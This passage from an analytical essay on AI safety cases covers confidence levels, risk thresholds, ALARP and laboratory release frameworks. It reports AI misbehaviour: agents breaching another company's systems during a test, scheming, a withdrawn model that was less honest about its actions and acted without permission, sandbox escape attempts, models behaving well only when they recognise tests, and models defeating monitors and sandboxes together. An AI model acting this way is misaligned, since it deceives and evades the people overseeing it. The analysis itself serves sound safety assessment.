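A better rule would change the figure, though not always by much. Detection, revision and shutdown must all succeed, so some form of multiplication is right for them. However, Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may support all three, in which case the doubts about them overlap. If the doubts overlapped completely, 95% confidence in each part would be enough. As long as all seven parts are necessary, the figure for each must be between 95% and about 99.3%.

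Redundancy could help more. For example, the developer might learn of new attacks both from criminals' online chat groups and from reports shared by companies' security teams. If each source independently had a 92% chance of revealing an attack, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 99.4%. But an attacker who tries to stay hidden could evade both, so the real figure would be lower.

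Even if the 95% confidence in the 7-day claim is reliable, a decision also depends on how much harm an attack would do if the claim is false. Suppose an attack costs $1 billion if the claim is true. If the remaining 5% is the chance that shutdown takes an eighth day and raises the cost to $1.2 billion, the expected loss from an attack is $1.01 billion. If it is the chance that nobody notices the attack for months, at a cost of $100 billion, the expected loss is nearly $6 billion.

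Barrett and colleagues describe a related difficulty with leaving some doubt about detection unresolved. The developer monitors for new attacks because nobody can foresee them, so nobody can say how much harm a missed attack would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that the safety case doesn't depend on predicting the attack.

Developers and evaluators find rough numbers more useful for deciding what to investigate first. A developer with 20 unresolved defeaters can start with those that are likely to be correct and easy to check, and so find out sooner if the case will fail.

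Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might be adequate for the models of early 2025 but expected more capable models to need other arguments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents coordinated during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A developer of such models can't argue that they are unable to attack anyone, so it has to show that its safeguards work.

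### Risk thresholds, tiers and proportionality

An assessor with a confidence figure still needs a limit to compare it with. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies state how much risk is too much. For example, a company could limit how much a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They thought risk estimates were too unreliable to be the direct basis for each release decision. They recommended that companies use the risk threshold to set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and base most decisions on those.

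Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds, but someone still has to decide what level of capability makes the risk unacceptable. Two experts could agree that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major attack is too high but disagree about which test score corresponds to it. If the company publishes only the score, outsiders can't see how much risk the company thinks that score implies.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the Code and accept very different risks. A company that signs the safety chapter must define tiers of risk, justify them and explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessment, and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out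 the company's rules for complying with European and Californian law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally.

Researchers with a background in traditional safety engineering prefer to apply its principles to AI. The BIG argument (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, is a pattern for AI safety cases that are "balanced, integrated and grounded". It covers safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, and keeps the established principle that safety work should be proportionate to risk. This principle helps a developer decide how much work to do, but not how much remaining risk to accept.

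Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply ALARP to frontier AI. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem, because the person responsible for the risk can deploy the model once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate.

Under ALARP, a developer could never stop reducing risk if the harm were infinite. Any measure that made the catastrophe even slightly less likely would have an infinite benefit, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The test works only if someone puts a finite value on the loss.

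ALARP can be very demanding if the loss of humanity is given a finite value. Valuing 8 billion lives at £2 million each gives a loss of £16 quadrillion. A safeguard that reduced the chance of that loss from 2 in a million to 1 in a million would be worth £16 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £160 billion on it. Many delays to a release would cost less than that. HSE derived its value from small risks to individuals and didn't intend it for the end of humanity, so the calculation shows only what the ordinary rule would require.

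### The criticism of alignment safety cases

Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases so far. They call this work "alignment safety cases", after the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They mainly object that these cases justify a model after its developers have built it. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test in which a bird hits the propeller is only one part of the argument for its safety. They argue that many alignment safety cases instead conclude that a model is safe because nobody found a serious problem at the end.

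They would start with hazards and trace each one through the model's life cycle. In their example, a model can help someone make a chemical or biological weapon because its training data included relevant information. Developers can't remove all of that information, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, they also teach the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible for the risk then has to decide whether to accept what remains, including any side effects of the training, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

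Feakins and colleagues also object to definitions of harm that begin at billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. A developer who uses such a definition could overlook the same fault in a model when it causes smaller harms, such as psychological damage to users. They add that researchers sometimes split a safety case into separate parts, such as one for the first stage of training, even though decisions at one stage affect the risk at another.

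The comparison with engines may overstate how much design can prove. An engineer can calculate the stress on a blade before anyone makes it, but nobody can predict in the same way what a large model will do after a change to its training. The safety case therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model. It should still cover the earlier decisions, because they help the assessor judge what the tests might have missed.

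Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical about safety cases for a different reason: according to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod case shows that Greenblatt's worry is realistic, although the people who failed there worked in assurance, not alignment.

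Feakins and colleagues also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They treat the remaining scheming as a risk that the developer might accept. That reduction is good evidence that the technique has an effect, but a rate of 1% doesn't show that the remaining risk is tolerable, because that depends on how often the model has an opportunity to scheme and what happens when it schemes.

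### What laboratories publish

OpenAI states its standard for releasing a dangerous model in words rather than numbers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also meet this standard during development. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

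"Sufficiently minimize" includes no test of gross disproportion, although it sounds like ALARP. An assessor can't tell from the phrase when a risk is small enough or what sacrifice the company must make to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues compare levels such as "High" to SILs. The comparison is only partly right, because SIL 3 sets a range for how often a safety function may fail, while "High" describes how dangerous the model could be.

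In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of safety cases to training. OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, whereas much of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticised covered deployment but not training.

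*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes how a safety case for a training run should be approved. After the training team finishes the case, another employee writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and separately assesses the risk, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case, and a discovery that might invalidate it, such as a new security vulnerability, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

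These rules determine who decides, but not how much risk they may accept. When each reviewer has a veto, the most cautious one sets the confidence required. If one reviewer wants 95% confidence, another 99% and a third 99.9%, the run needs 99.9%. But all of them work for the company that wants the model, and they may all rely on the same documents.

The dissent resembles what Barrett and colleagues recommend. They expect a developer's team to argue for safety, as a defence lawyer argues for a client, and want other people, including some from outside the company, to argue against it. In one of their examples, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found it vulnerable to an accidental launch.

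In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the guidelines, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that implementing them fully would be far better than current practice. He still doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about relying on lists, since a developer can complete every item and miss a danger that isn't listed.

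Later in 2026, OpenAI introduced a safety review before each stage, from research to employee use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the test as whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is another verbal standard, but the required protection depends on what the model can reach. A model that only employees can use needs a different case from one that anyone can use, just as a low-power reactor trial requires less confidence than full-power operation.

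OpenAI's clearest published decision rested on a comparison between a new model and its predecessor. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a newspaper interview that Mowshowitz quotes, the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about its actions and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A rule that each model must be at least as well behaved as the last is easy to apply and doesn't require estimating a probability. But if the predecessor was too dangerous, an equally dangerous successor would pass. A successor that behaves equally well but is more capable would also pass, and it could do more harm.

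Anthropic has also described risk in words rather than numbers. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of policies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that the developer has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". In 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for its model Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Opus 5.5. An assessor can tell from these ratings that Anthropic considered Opus 5.5 riskier, but not whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

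A measured rate is more informative, but it is still not a probability of harm. Asianet Newsable reports that Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox, a closed computing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. If it behaved the same way in a million real tasks, and 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeded, there would be 15,000 attempts and 15 escapes. The expected loss would depend on what the model did after escaping, which the 1.5% doesn't measure. The rate in real use could also be much lower if the tests gave the model unusual reasons to escape.

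OpenAI has since proposed an industry-wide standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a plan in which companies must demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits could move as confidence in safety techniques grows. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI published, and that the plan doesn't settle how it would be enforced.

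### Assumptions from older safety engineering

A frontier model may have a successor within weeks, whereas a reactor's shutdown system can run unchanged for years. The same model can also write a poem for one user and control software for another. The developer can limit some of this variation by restricting the tools the model can use and reviewing the safety case before adding more. But one version's safe record may not carry over to the next, as the cancelled Astra model shows.

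Data on small failures are plentiful. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, far more than a nuclear operator could study. These incidents can show how often a model breaks rules and which safeguards stop it, but not how often a broken rule would lead to a catastrophe. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, argued that learning from problems after release "guarantees periodic failures". He wants laboratories to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Airlines learn from incidents too, but a fault in an airliner usually crashes one aircraft at a time, while a fault in a model is present wherever people use it.

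Random tests are also poor evidence about attackers, who choose their inputs to get past the safeguard. If 1 prompt in a million defeats a safeguard, 5,000 random tests have a 0.5% chance of finding one that does. An attacker who uses a computer to try a million prompts has a 63% chance of finding one, and can then share any that work with others.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the earlier analysis, the test caught 90% of bad systems, so a pass reduced the chance that a system was bad from 5% to about 0.5%. Suppose instead that a bad model has an 80% chance of recognising the test and behaving well, and is otherwise caught 90% of the time. It would pass 82% of the time, so a pass would reduce the 5% only to about 4.1%. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models notice they are being tested, and to stop work if the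 rate exceeds a set limit.

For the same reason, independent evidence and independent protections are harder to find. Suppose a sandbox fails to contain a model 1 time in 100, and a monitor misses 1 escape in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen 1 time in 10,000. But a capable model, unlike a worn valve, might look for a way past the backup. If there is even a 0.5% chance that the model can defeat both protections together, the chance of an undetected escape rises to about 0.5%, about 50 times as high. OpenAI tests for this by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, although an assessor would also need to know that those models were trying as hard as they could.

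The largest difference is in the possible harm. Mowshowitz argues that some expected damage from training would be acceptable if the company could easily pay for it and did. No company could pay for unlimited damage. Under the threshold formula, a release that would bring £10 billion of benefit, but would cost £16 quadrillion if its safety claim were false, requires doubt about that claim to be below about 1 in 1.6 million. No method for judging these safety cases comes close to supporting that much confidence.

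But a false claim about a model would not always end in catastrophe. If it did so only once in 10,000 times, the expected loss from a false claim would be £1.6 trillion and the permissible doubt would be about 1 in 161, which is difficult to achieve but no longer absurd. Nobody has records from which to estimate the 1 in 10,000, so the developer has to support it with an argument about what would limit the damage. Training a model without live internet access, as OpenAI now recommends, provides part of that argument, because a misbehaving model can do less harm if it can't reach outside systems.
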